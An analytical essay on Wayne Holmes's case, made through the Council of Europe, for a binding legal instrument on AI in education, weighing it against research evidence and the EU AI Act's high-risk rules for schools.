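# Wayne Holmes's case for a European law on AI in education

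## How Holmes and the Council of Europe took up AI in education, 2022 to 2023

Wayne Holmes is Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education at University College London. He studies AI systems used for teaching, learning, assessment or running schools (AIED), and argues that they need their own binding rules, grounded in human rights. He has made this case mainly through the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states. In 2022, when that work first became public, he was an associate professor at the same university. By then he had co-written a 2019 book on AIED and a 2021 guide for policy makers for UNESCO.

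AIED covers products that have little in common. Holmes, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, sort them by whom they support. Learner-supporting AI deals with the pupil directly. An intelligent tutoring system, for instance, leads a pupil through a structured subject such as mathematics, with exercises and hints based on the pupil's earlier answers. Teacher-supporting AI is rarer. One such tool offers prompts and shortcuts while a teacher marks, but leaves the grade to the teacher. Institution-supporting AI does administrative work. The University of Texas at Austin launched a system called GRADE, which used test scores, academic background and letters of recommendation to recommend which applicants to admit. The university had dropped it by 2020 because of its biases. The categories overlap, since software that marks essays saves the teacher time and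 also decides the learner's result.

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. All 27 EU states belong to it, but so do 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in its member states, as it did in 2024 with the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe has no such power, and works through texts that governments negotiate. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it; the best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. A recommendation is a non-binding text that the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, addresses to the member states. The phrase "legal instrument", which appears throughout all the papers on AIED, covers both, so a government can support "a legal instrument" without having agreed to a treaty.

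The work began in November 2019, when the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on digital citizenship education. The ministers warned that AI could deeply affect interactions between educators and learners, and that its wider use in learning environments seemed premature. The Council of Europe was also preparing a general treaty on AI, which became the Framework Convention of 2024. The committee doing the preparatory work for the treaty had left education out of the sectors it examined, and Holmes and four co-authors set out to fill that gap.

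### The argument of the 2022 book

The co-authors were Jen Persson, who directs the campaign group defend digital me, and the academics Irene-Angelica Chounta, Barbara Wasson and Vania Dimitrova. The Council of Europe published their book in November 2022, with the usual notice that the opinions were the authors' own. The first part describes the connections between AI and education, including teaching people about AI. The second covers problems, from weak pedagogy to the export of American products. The third discusses human rights, democracy and the rule of law in turn, and the fourth contains a short conclusion and a list of needs.

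Much of the second part concerns missing evidence. Holmes and colleagues accept that researchers had shown that some tutoring systems work, but usually in short studies in limited settings. The independent evaluations tended to compare using a tool with using none, so any gain might have come from using technology in general. They measured academic progress but not effects on cognition, mental health or the teacher's role. Holmes and colleagues name three mathematics programs as exceptions. They therefore argue that AIED should face tests of safety and efficacy similar to those for medicines. They mostly do not claim to have found that the products do harm, but their argument is precautionary and does not need such a finding, because it puts the burden of proof on the seller.

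Holmes and his co-authors started from the rights set out in a 2021 primer that the Alan Turing Institute had written for the Council of Europe, and asked what each right would mean in a classroom. They began with the right to education, granting that tutoring software may bring some schooling to places without qualified teachers. But they said it does not fix the shortage of teachers, and they found little evidence that it provides the high-quality education to which children have a right. They argued that human dignity requires human teachers to do the teaching, assessment and accreditation unless someone can show that handing a task to a machine does not risk violating the child's dignity. Under the right to autonomy, no child should be subject to a significant decision made solely by an AI system, and families should be able to contest such decisions. The right to be heard would let a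 child or parent refuse an AI tool without the child's education suffering. On discrimination, they pointed out that the early users of AI in education came mostly from richer school systems, so models trained on those pupils' data may fit other pupils badly.

The book is most persuasive on privacy, consent and protection from economic exploitation, which belong together. A teacher who watches a pupil closely soon forgets most of what they saw, but a company can store the same observations off-site, compare them across hundreds of thousands of children and build products from them. In most other markets for AI, an adult customer could decline, but a pupil has to be in school. Under data protection law, consent counts only if a person can refuse it without detriment, so Holmes and colleagues conclude that it cannot be the legal basis for processing a pupil's data where the school requires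 an AI tool.

They support the point with cases. The Swedish data protection authority fined a school €20,000 for testing facial recognition to record attendance. The students had consented, but the authority ruled their consent invalid because of the imbalance of power between student and school. The Polish authority fined a primary school €5,000 for checking children's biometric data at the canteen door, although the parents had agreed in writing. When Covid-19 led to the cancellation of examinations in 2020, the English regulator Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate Organization used algorithms that based individual students' grades partly on their school's past results. A digital rights group threatened to sue Ofqual. The Norwegian data protection authority challenged the International Baccalaureate, and some students received higher grades, but the authority had to close the case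 because the organisation's main office was in the UK.

These cases support a new law less strongly than the authors suggest. In Sweden and Poland the existing law worked. The Norwegian case ran into a problem of jurisdiction, which a treaty might ease but a recommendation would not. All four cases concern administration, whereas in the book the authors worry most about software that teaches. On commercial exploitation, they write that data protection law already protects children but that the authorities do not enforce it sufficiently, which sounds like an argument for better-funded regulators.

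They answer that data protection guards the wrong thing, because its rules on biometric data concentrate on identifying people and do not address processing meant to influence how a person behaves. AIED is meant to influence how children think and learn, which makes it a matter of "child protection". The case for a separate legal instrument for education depends on this argument, yet it has the least evidence behind it, since they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the products do to a developing mind. They also point out that the Turing Institute's primer lists special legal instruments for cybercrime, biomedicine and aviation but none for education, and they call this gap a danger that needs urgent attention.

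The closing needs analysis, which Holmes and colleagues label provisional and sometimes provocative, has fourteen items and a fifteenth that sums them up. The most important item for what followed is a call for robust regulation, addressing human and child rights, before AI tools enter classrooms. The process would be similar to medicine's stepped safety trials and would cover a product's whole life. Several other items would also need legal force. Holmes and colleagues say that parents should be able to exercise democratic rights over purchases that affect their children, and that going to school should not turn a child into a compulsory research subject or product tester. They also say that learners should keep the rights to their data and intellectual property, and that if a company develops a model in state-funded schools, the model should at least be open access. In the remaining items,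 they call for independent large-scale research, training for teachers, and curricula that cover how AI affects people as well as how it works. They do not choose between a convention and a recommendation anywhere in the list.

The Council of Europe has since condensed the book into a short information note, *Artificial Intelligence and Education*. Its strategic considerations include critical monitoring, guidance based on values, and support for educators. Neither these considerations nor the recommendations include the demand for regulation before tools enter classrooms.

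The book's judgments of what AI can do are also dated, because the authors finished it before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In their definitions, a typical chatbot tells a student where the next class is, and they describe language models such as GPT-3 as impressive but prone to writing nonsense. The argument from compulsory schooling does not depend on these judgments.

### From the conference to the ministers

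The authors had presented the book a few weeks before its publication, at a working conference in Strasbourg on 18 and 19 October 2022. About 40 people took part, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2024), the official report of the event. They included academics, staff of UNESCO, the EU and the OECD, representatives of civil society, and members of the Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU), which is made up of member states' representatives. Holmes summarised the book and ended by asking what an instrument to protect learners from harm would look like, if they need one.

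Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee drafting the general AI treaty, said the treaty would set out general principles and each policy area should then develop its own instrument. This gave the education proposal a place in the Council of Europe's plans. Dimitrova reported early results from a survey of member states, which had received 26 responses, some from the same country. General AI policies existed, but few dealt with education, and only one response mentioned any policy on monitoring and evaluation.

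The workshop participants discussed an imaginary school that had bought three AI products. An 11-year-old mistook the chatbot for a classmate. A 16-year-old disputed a grade from the automatic marker, and the teachers could only reply that this was how the system worked. A 13-year-old with a poor internet connection at home fell behind because the system based its recommendations on online homework. One group wanted schools to buy only from certified and audited companies, comparing this to healthcare and aviation. Another group, assigned to the rule of law, preferred a law that names no particular technology, since technology changes faster than statutes. Its members found binding law clearer than guidelines but worried that compliance costs would hurt start-ups and strengthen monopolies.

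Holmes led the final discussion, on what should come next. The Council of Europe report of that session includes the view that a legally binding instrument would have the greatest effect and so might benefit children the most. The view is unattributed, so it cannot be counted as Holmes's own. Participants welcomed the start of work towards an instrument. But the audience was friendly, and participants themselves noted that too few civil society organisations had come and that industry had little representation. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, an invited speaker, doubted how far regulators could enforce any rules.

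Villano Qiriazi, head of the Council of Europe's Education Department, told the conference that the work would go to the education ministers in September 2023. In July 2023, Holmes and eight others held a workshop on legal and organisational requirements at the main academic conference on AIED, in Tokyo (described in Holmes, Stracke and colleagues, 2023, in *AI and Education*). One of the eight, Beth Havinga, joined Holmes and Persson in writing the 2024 preparatory study for a legal instrument.

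The ministers met in Strasbourg on 28 and 29 September. A paper prepared for them, the Council of Europe's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Education*, argued that regulation was "crucial" because of the possible effects on behaviour and child development, but accepted that AI might improve teaching. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe launches its “Learners First” education strategy* reported that the meeting launched an education strategy for 2024 to 2030 with five resolutions. The ministers also welcomed the proposal for a legal instrument on AI in education, which gave the project political backing it had lacked until then. Their welcome created no legal duty, and it did not commit any state to a treaty, since a "legal instrument" can be binding or non-binding.

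### What Holmes's role was

According to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Wayne Holmes*, Holmes "is leading" the Council of Europe's expert group on AI and education, and the group "is developing legislation". An earlier biography, DEFI Cambridge's *Wayne Holmes*, contains the same two claims. In a third biography, published for a rectors' conference by EUNIS, an association for university IT, he leads the "project" rather than the expert group.

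The Council of Europe's own papers support a narrower description of Holmes's role. He was a member of the expert group, was named first among the book's five authors, presented the book in Strasbourg, and led the closing discussion. The official conference report identifies no head of the group and shows the work spread among its members: Chounta and Wasson ran the workshops, Dimitrova presented the survey, and Persson summed up the two days. Holmes may well have led the group in practice, but the claim that he did rests on the biographies.

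The phrase "developing legislation" is misleading, whoever led the work. The first summary of the conference, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2022), came closest to supporting it. According to that summary, the expert group organised the event and launched a project to develop a legal instrument "for consideration by the full Council", so even there the experts were to prepare a text for others to consider. The revised summary of March 2023, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023), lists the Education Department as the organiser and omits the sentence about the launch.

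Those others are governments. The CDEDU advises the Committee of Ministers and, under its authority, steers the organisation's work on education, according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU)* (2025). Only the Committee of Ministers can adopt a recommendation or a convention, and a convention binds only the states that ratify it. The expert work has also moved closer to governments since January 2026, with states appointing the 15 members of a new committee, EDU-IA, according to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026).

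## What the 2024 study says a law should require

After the education ministers welcomed the idea of a legal instrument, Beth Havinga, Wayne Holmes and Jen Persson wrote a study to prepare for it. The Council of Europe published it in October 2024 as *Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Education*. Seventeen other members of the expert group contributed, but the opinions are the three authors' own.

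### The case for a separate law

Havinga, Holmes and Persson argue in seven steps, beginning with the spread of AIED. Schools have bought it for about a decade with little public notice, and ChatGPT sped up its spread. They count at least 25 categories of AIED, only one of which is generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Some of the AI in schools comes inside general software such as Microsoft Office. A small classroom app may also send a pupil's words to another company's model, which the pupil has never heard of.

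The second step in the argument, also made in the 2022 book, is that independent evidence at scale is lacking. Researchers have published thousands of studies, but nearly all measure one tool's effect on test scores in one setting, and few cover wider effects. Meanwhile, companies sell schools unaudited systems that they say detect autism with 96% accuracy or predict self-harm.

Next the authors argue that children and education are special cases. Children are still developing, so a violation of their rights may affect them for life, and most have to be in school. Existing law deals with general harms such as bias and the misuse of data, but rarely with children in mind. For example, developers mostly train their systems on adults' data, so the results may not fit a child. The fifth step concerns harms specific to education, which the authors say no regulation addresses. A product may use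 a poor teaching method, take control away from the teacher, or leave pupils so reliant on it that their writing and critical thinking suffer.

The 2024 study concedes that all these educational problems are older than AI, and says that AI can make each of them worse. This invites the objection that schools also adopt textbooks and reading schemes that nobody has tested in a large trial. The study does not explain why software should face a stricter rule than these materials. The best answer is probably that the software is opaque, whereas a teacher can read a textbook before using it.

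The sixth step is that AIED will probably widen the gap between pupils with good access to technology and those without. The last is that current policy does not protect learners and teachers enough. On this point the study cites a Council of Europe survey in which only one in five member states said that the use of AI in education was regulated, while more than half did not answer the question. Holmes co-wrote the survey report, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Education Across Europe*, with Chounta, Cyndecka and five others.

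The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If both shares refer to the same group of states, at least about two in five of those that answered reported some regulation. The Council of Europe also carried out the survey in September and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. By 2026 nearly two-thirds of European education systems addressed AI in a national strategy, guidance or policy framework, according to the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). Much of that is non-binding guidance, so the legal gap may be as wide as before.

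### How much evidence there is

The authors' most demanding proposal depends on the second step. They write in its heading that there is "no robust independent evidence at scale" for AIED, but in the text below they make the more modest claim that very few studies are independent and very few are large. In the heading of the March draft, the Council of Europe's *Preparatory study for the development of a legal instrument* (2024), they denied that there was evidence of "efficacy", although they said in the next paragraph that most existing studies assess efficacy. They changed the word to "effectiveness" in the published heading. In medicine, efficacy means that a treatment works under trial conditions and effectiveness means that it works in ordinary use, so on that reading the new wording is easier to defend.

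Holmes had made the same point on his own a year earlier in *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023), a report for the world federation of teachers' unions. He sorted more than 150 products into about two dozen types. For each type, he compared the benefits that developers claim with those supported by robust, independent research at scale, and he repeatedly found "very limited" evidence. He called on teachers and their unions to demand independent evidence of efficacy and safety and to press for more regulation and oversight, but he did not propose a treaty.

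Holmes allowed one exception, intelligent tutoring systems, which have had some independent research at scale in the United States. He discounted that research, much as the 2022 book had done, because it usually compares using a tool with using none. Yet a school deciding whether to buy a tutoring system needs that comparison to know whether pupils would learn more than they do now. The search he describes was also mainly for products, so "very limited" is an expert's judgement, not the result of a systematic review. Holmes warned that nobody can assess AIED as a whole, only particular types and applications, but the heading in the preparatory study does not reflect that warning.

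The evidence on generative AI has improved since 2024. In a field experiment in Türkiye, students did 48% better in the short term with GPT-4's standard interface and 127% better with a version designed for tutoring, according to the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). Irene-Angelica Chounta, who co-wrote the 2022 book with Holmes, told the European Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (2026) that students who had used the standard interface did 17% worse in later tests, after the researchers took the tool away.

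Other results favour the technology. The OECD cites a 31% cut in the time secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources, which counts against Holmes's 2023 view that AIED was unlikely to save teachers much time. It also cites a nine-percentage-point rise in pass rates when inexperienced tutors had AI support.

In September 2026 the European Commission published *Friend or foe?*, a review of the research on generative AI. Its main finding is that the effect on learning depends on how students use the tool. In experiments, students who engaged with it constructively tended to learn more, and those who took its output at face value could learn less. The Commission adds that PISA 2025, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, confirmed this, although a survey cannot rule out that stronger students use AI better. The review also found that educational tools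 generally produce better learning than general-purpose ones, and it called for large, representative, long-term studies in Europe.

The 2024 study's claim that there is no good evidence is therefore no longer accurate, at least for short-term learning with generative AI. It still holds for long-term effects, and the Commission reviewed only one of the study's 25 categories. Chounta also supports the study's legal point that no rule requires an educational AI tool to show cognitive benefits before compulsory schools use it.

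But her briefing also points to a difficulty for the proposal, because she associates the cognitive risks mostly with general-purpose AI that students use without a teacher's guidance, and the benefits with software designed for learning. A test that products must pass before schools adopt them would apply mainly to the learning software and do little about a chatbot on a pupil's own phone. According to the European Commission, four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025, and the OECD (2026) points out that much of this use is beyond the control of any institution. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, judged that under current patterns of use the risks to students outweigh the benefits, according to *New Brookings report warns*, a notice from the European teachers' unions (ETUCE).

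### Consent, self-regulation and standards

The 2022 book had already argued that pupils cannot freely consent to a tool that their school requires. Havinga, Holmes and Persson add that few students of any age can understand what a company may do with their data. Consent is also valid only if a person can withdraw it as easily as they gave it, which is impossible once a company has trained a model on the data. They report with alarm that one German state dropped the need for consent, reasoning that a school can declare a tool mandatory. The state and the researchers agree that consent does not work as a legal basis in compulsory schooling, but the state put nothing in its place, which is a good argument for a law that limits what schools can impose.

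Industry representatives often suggest self-regulation, according to the authors, who object that nobody enforces it and that companies can use it to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The authors acknowledge that representatives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have called for regulation that goes further. They are more positive about technical standards, because a law would need standards to spell out its requirements. But general AI standards rarely deal with education, companies are free to ignore them, and many are behind a paywall.

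### Five areas for regulation

The 2024 study then lists five areas that may need rules specific to education, and says there are others. It presents everything in the list as "possible regulatory needs" and contains no draft articles for a law.

The first of the five areas, and the one that would change the market most, is protecting learners' rights before a product reaches the classroom. The authors say current rules mostly offer redress after harm has happened. They suggest requiring robust independent evidence, at scale, that any AI-enabled technology is effective and safe before an educational setting can use it.

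The second is harmful material, such as a chatbot's instructions for self-harm. The study says developers should eliminate illegal content and governments should agree on how educational tools handle stereotypes and bias. It also calls for protecting freedom of expression and accuracy, which can conflict with filtering. It mentions Google's attempt to prevent harm in its Gemini image generator, which had unintended consequences in 2024.

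The third proposal deals with products built on other products. If a teacher introduces an app that treats some pupils unfairly, the fault may lie in the app, in another application it is built on, in the underlying model or in the training data, and each company can blame the next. The authors want rules that define this chain and specify the responsibilities at each layer. This is one of their strongest proposals, because a school may have no dealings with the companies further down the chain and cannot solve the problem by choosing its supplier carefully.

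The fourth would forbid products to exploit or manipulate learners and teachers, and would add checks that the teaching method is sound. These checks would be hard to write. In his 2023 report, Holmes favoured constructivist methods, in which students build knowledge through activity and inquiry, over direct transfer from teacher to student. Chounta stresses that beginners, which most pupils are in most subjects, learn more from explicit, structured instruction. The two views can be partly reconciled, but a regulator would have to decide how much guidance counts as sound practice, and experts from the same group would give it different advice.

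The fifth is transparency. Developers would have to disclose how they trained a system and what it is for, in a form others can check. Where applicable, they would also have to give examples of its unintended consequences.

Havinga, Holmes and Persson leave much of the detail to governments. They end with questions for discussion, including what mechanism should ensure that AI systems are safe and effective, and what level of harm and bias is acceptable.

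### The policy brief and its three options

The preparatory study does not explicitly choose between a convention and a recommendation. It leans towards a convention, since its explanation of why a legal instrument is needed lists the benefits of the Council of Europe's conventions, including enforcement. The Council of Europe's *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, an undated policy brief that appeared in 2025 or later, makes the choice explicit.

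The brief compares three options. Voluntary guidelines and industry self-regulation are quick, flexible and good for innovation, but nobody can enforce them. National laws can suit each country's schools, but they leave cross-border products outside national control and let companies exploit the weakest rules. A binding international instrument would harmonise the rules and put children's rights first, but it would take time and require agreement among many governments, some of which may resist. The Council of Europe recommends the binding instrument as the most effective option.

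The brief's options leave out a recommendation from the Committee of Ministers. This would give all 46 states a common standard without binding them, and governments might well find it easier to accept. The brief covers non-binding frameworks only in its first option, where it groups them with self-regulation by companies, but a text negotiated by governments should be assessed separately.

The brief's requirements for evidence are also weaker. It includes independent audits and would hold institutions accountable for ensuring that their tools are effective and safe. But none of its six proposals requires proof before a product enters a classroom, so some of the burden seems to have moved from companies to schools.

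### The comparison with medicines

The demand for proof before use comes from a comparison with medicines, which Holmes and his co-authors had already made in 2022. In a fuller version, Havinga, Holmes and Persson argue that drugs are designed to affect the body and AIED to affect the mind, especially a child's developing mind, and that there would be little reason to use AIED if it had no effect. Yet AIED goes through almost none of the trials that medicines do, so teachers have to rely on anecdotes and marketing. Holmes and his co-authors admit that bad drugs sometimes get through.

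The comparison with drugs is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it has problems as a model for a procedure. The first is that software changes. A drug keeps the same chemistry after approval, but a company can update a tutoring program every week. The study criticizes the EU AI Act on similar grounds, since a product could meet the Act's requirements when a school first installs it and later drift away from them unnoticed. The study's own rule would have the same weakness, because a developer might replace the language model inside a program before the results of a year-long trial came out. A workable law would have to define which changes require a new trial, oblige companies to report changes by their suppliers, and require continued monitoring of results in schools.

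The second problem is how evidence "at scale" can exist before anyone uses the product. Read literally, the rule would prevent schools from taking part in the trials it requires. Medicine solves this by testing in stages. Education could do the same, starting with a few volunteers, then some classrooms, then a randomised trial across many schools before the product goes on general sale. But the pupils in these trials would be research subjects. The 2022 book insisted that attending school must not make a child a compulsory research subject, and in the 2024 study the authors doubt that minors can give valid consent. Families would need a real right to refuse, with ordinary teaching for their children if they did, which is hard to arrange when the rest of the class is using the tool.

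The experiment in Türkiye shows that useful trials are possible and what they need to measure. If the researchers had measured students' performance only while they had GPT-4, the tool would have passed easily. But even a well-designed trial cannot reveal effects on development that take years to appear, and those effects worry the authors most.

They also use the drug industry to answer the objection that regulation would hold back innovation. This is the main industry objection they discuss, though they cite nobody who makes it. They reply that there is little evidence for it, and that the pharmaceutical industry is among both the most regulated and the most innovative in the world. This shows that strict regulation and innovation can coexist, but not how much the regulation costs. Drug companies can recover the cost of trials through patents and high prices, but few schools could pay such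 prices. Large companies would cope better than start-ups, as participants at the 2022 conference had feared. Developers would also have little reason to fund trials in smaller languages, and the study already raises the concern that many products exist only in English.

The study's better economic argument is about market size. Companies now face different rules in each country, and almost 65% of European educational technology companies told an industry alliance that they had considered leaving Europe. Under the study's plan, a licence from one member state would be valid in all of them, so companies could spread the cost of approval over a larger market. But governments would have to accept trials from countries with other curricula and languages, and the authors themselves criticise existing research for testing one tool in one context.

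### Tuomi's alternative

Ilkka Tuomi, a member of the expert group, starts from different assumptions. In *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain*, a 2024 paper for the Council of Europe, he argues that regulators cannot foresee most of the harms they want to prevent, because people constantly invent new uses for AI and the effect of each use depends on its social setting. He therefore thinks that law should deal with the use and impact of AI systems, whereas technology regulation often concentrates on the product. Tuomi wrote a survey of AIED with Holmes in 2022, and he is among the contributors to the published preparatory study, though not to its March draft.

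Tuomi also wants regulation to push developers towards tools that support education, whereas others propose guardrails against expected harm. Those responsible would assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights, but also whether it helps people develop agency, meaning their ability to pursue goals they consider important, and whether it does so fairly. He rejects checklists for this, because the people concerned have to negotiate the answer in each case. A registry of problems and solutions would help policy makers learn, although he admits that many important concerns are long-term and never show up as incidents.

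He does not oppose legislation. He thinks law can supply incentives and sanctions that align companies' interests with education policy. But it needs a shared idea of what education is for, and he finds it unclear which concepts could provide one. Hard rules also work only if teachers have the competence to apply them.

The Commission's finding that results depend on how students use generative AI supports Tuomi. A parent cannot learn from a chatbot's certificate whether a child will use the chatbot to think or to copy. But when policy makers learn from mistakes, some pupils have to live through them and cannot leave school to avoid them. Agency is also harder to measure than test results, so the assessment could easily become the formality that Tuomi wants to avoid. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring trials for foreseeable harms, such as the loss of learning in Türkiye,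 and a registry for the rest. Tuomi suggests that "acceptable evidence" of a benefit could justify using an AI system for teaching. He therefore disagrees with the preparatory study less about whether evidence matters than about how much is enough and who should judge it.

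## Holmes and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education

The EU AI Act already binds the 27 Council of Europe states that belong to the EU, so a new law on AIED has to add something to it. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. It requires disclosure for some other systems, such as chatbots that people might mistake for humans, and leaves most software alone. Both the bans and the high-risk list cover uses in education.

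Havinga, Holmes and Persson criticised the Act in a preparatory study for the Council of Europe, published in October 2024. Because they worked from a draft, some of their criticisms do not fit the final law, and the article numbers they cite are the draft's. The study still called the Act "emerging", although it had entered into force on 1 August. A brief search found no comments on the Act by Holmes alone, so the criticisms are attributed here to all three authors.

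### The four high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses by sector. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) sets out the four uses for education. Limante, a legal officer in the European Commission's AI Office, explains that they cover institutions at every level, from primary schools to adult education, but only systems that affect learners. Software that affects teachers may fall under the rules on employment.

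- **Admission.** This covers systems that decide who gets into an institution or assign people to one. GRADE, the abandoned Texas system, would probably count if a European university used it. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions would not.
- **Evaluating learning outcomes.** The Act includes cases where the results "steer the learning process". An automatic marker for exams that count towards a final grade is a clear example.
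- **Assessing the appropriate level of education.** A placement test that recommends a beginner or advanced class belongs here. So does software that recommends a special-needs placement from IQ tests and medical history.
- **Monitoring tests.** This covers systems that look for cheating during an exam, for instance through facial recognition or analysis of keystrokes.

Most of these examples come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, which also gives examples of systems outside the high-risk list. A plagiarism checker for homework is outside it because nobody is sitting a test. A detector of AI-written coursework would probably be outside the monitoring category for the same reason. Yet Havinga, Holmes and Persson worry about these detectors, which can lead to false accusations against students, and they point out that OpenAI withdrew its own because of low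 accuracy. They also thought the high-risk list would include career guidance, but the Commission now excludes a platform that recommends courses to school-leavers based on their stated interests, since the students make the decision themselves.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement, or does preparatory work. A program that averages the marks a teacher has already given is exempt. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document that decision and register the system.

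The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. This limit matters in education, where software is often designed to evaluate individuals. The European Commission does not seem to apply it consistently. In one of its examples, an invigilator suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to check the student's keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission treats the system as exempt because it improves a completed human activity, but it is hard to see how the system could do this without profiling the student. The examples are only guidance, and in June 2026 the Commission was still consulting on its draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems.

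### Duties and dates

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to identify and reduce the risks, including any to people under 18. It must use suitable data, test the system's accuracy and security, and design the system so a person can oversee it. It then declares that the system conforms to the Act, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it has to keep monitoring the system.

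Providers of high-risk AI systems for education assess their own compliance with the Act. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Self-assessment falls far short of the independent evidence that the preparatory study calls for.

The school or university is the "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. It has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public institutions must also assess the system's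 effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

Breaking most of these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online guide to the law. People affected can complain to a national authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision that relied on a high-risk system. These rights partly meet the preparatory study's call for accessible remedies. But an explanation does not change a grade, and the Act gives families no right to an explanation if the school's tool is not on the high-risk list.

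None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The EU delayed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

If a system is on the market before the December 2027 deadline, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies have a reason to launch before the deadline, because a company that has sold one unit by then may go on selling the same design to everyone else. A private school could therefore buy a new licence in 2029 for a grading system that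 has never met the requirements.

### The ban on emotion recognition

The Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Limante explains that "emotions" is meant broadly and that the Act's examples, such as happiness and embarrassment, are not a complete list. Using a camera to show a teacher which pupils looked amused or ashamed would break the ban.

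Havinga, Holmes and Persson object that the exception matches the way companies sell monitoring tools to schools, as support for mental health or as security. They fear that children will be exposed to some of the most intrusive products at school, where they cannot refuse them. They describe an exception for "health and safety", but the final law is narrower. It requires medical or safety reasons, and its preamble gives therapeutic systems as an example. A general wellbeing dashboard would probably not qualify as medical. "Safety" is vaguer, so a company selling cameras to detect aggression would have a better chance of qualifying. A product that fit the exception would still be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately under biometrics.

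The bigger gap is in the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only systems that work from biometric data such as a face or a voice. The study also mentions software that reads what pupils write on screen and looks for signs of self-harm or extremism. This software works from words, so its seller does not need the exception. It does not fit any of the four education uses either. The European Commission says the education list does not cover monitoring behaviour outside tests, for instance to spot bullying in corridors, although such monitoring could be high-risk if it identified people remotely from biometric data. The criticism therefore still holds, and for this software the problem is worse than the authors thought.

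### Uneven risks and changing products

Havinga, Holmes and Persson next object that a single risk category cannot suit a whole class of technology. Eye-tracking can be intrusive when a company uses it to build profiles of pupils, but a disabled pupil may need it to take part in lessons. They doubt that the Act's approach can deal with this difference.

The final law handles their eye-tracking example fairly well, because it classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Eye-tracking used to detect cheating in an exam is high-risk, while eye-tracking that lets a pupil control a computer is outside the four education uses. Even a high-risk label does not ban a tool, so a pupil who needs it can still have it.

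The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category an AI learning companion that adapts lessons for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD, provided that it does not assess or grade them, so its provider has none of the high-risk duties. These pupils may benefit most from such a tool, but they may also be the least able to notice when it works badly for them. The Act does not settle what a school should do when a proctoring system works for most students but wrongly flags a few disabled ones.

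The authors worry that products will gradually stop meeting the requirements after installation, partly because, they claim, schools have no duty to monitor a product throughout its use. That claim is no longer correct for high-risk systems. Both the school and the provider must monitor the system, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

But schools base their monitoring on the instructions for use, which the provider writes. A school could follow them, report every malfunction and still not find out whether its pupils were learning less. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so software that adapts constantly may not need a new assessment. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan on providers, who will instead get only guidance with a voluntary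 template, expected by September 2027. The authors' criticism still applies in full to products outside the high-risk list.

### How to use AI, and whether to use it

Havinga, Holmes and Persson complain that the Act shows schools how to identify and use high-risk tools but lacks robust rules on "if" they should use them with children. This is their best criticism of the Act, and it is largely correct.

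The Act partly addresses whether AI should be used at all. It bans some uses, including AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age and causes significant harm. Public institutions must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people before they use it. But a school could record a serious risk to its pupils in that assessment, describe some precautions and still use the system. The Act sets no minimum age for any of the four high-risk uses in education.

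Part of the explanation is that the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market, and its treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schools to the member states. The EU can set conditions for selling a tutoring program, but it cannot easily decide whether seven-year-olds should learn to read from one. Governments could decide this together through the Council of Europe, if they were willing.

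The authors also object that a "high-risk" category implies an acceptable level of risk, and they ask how a school could square that with children's rights. It does, but so does the approval of medicines, their own model. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough. The difference is that a drug company has to demonstrate the benefits.

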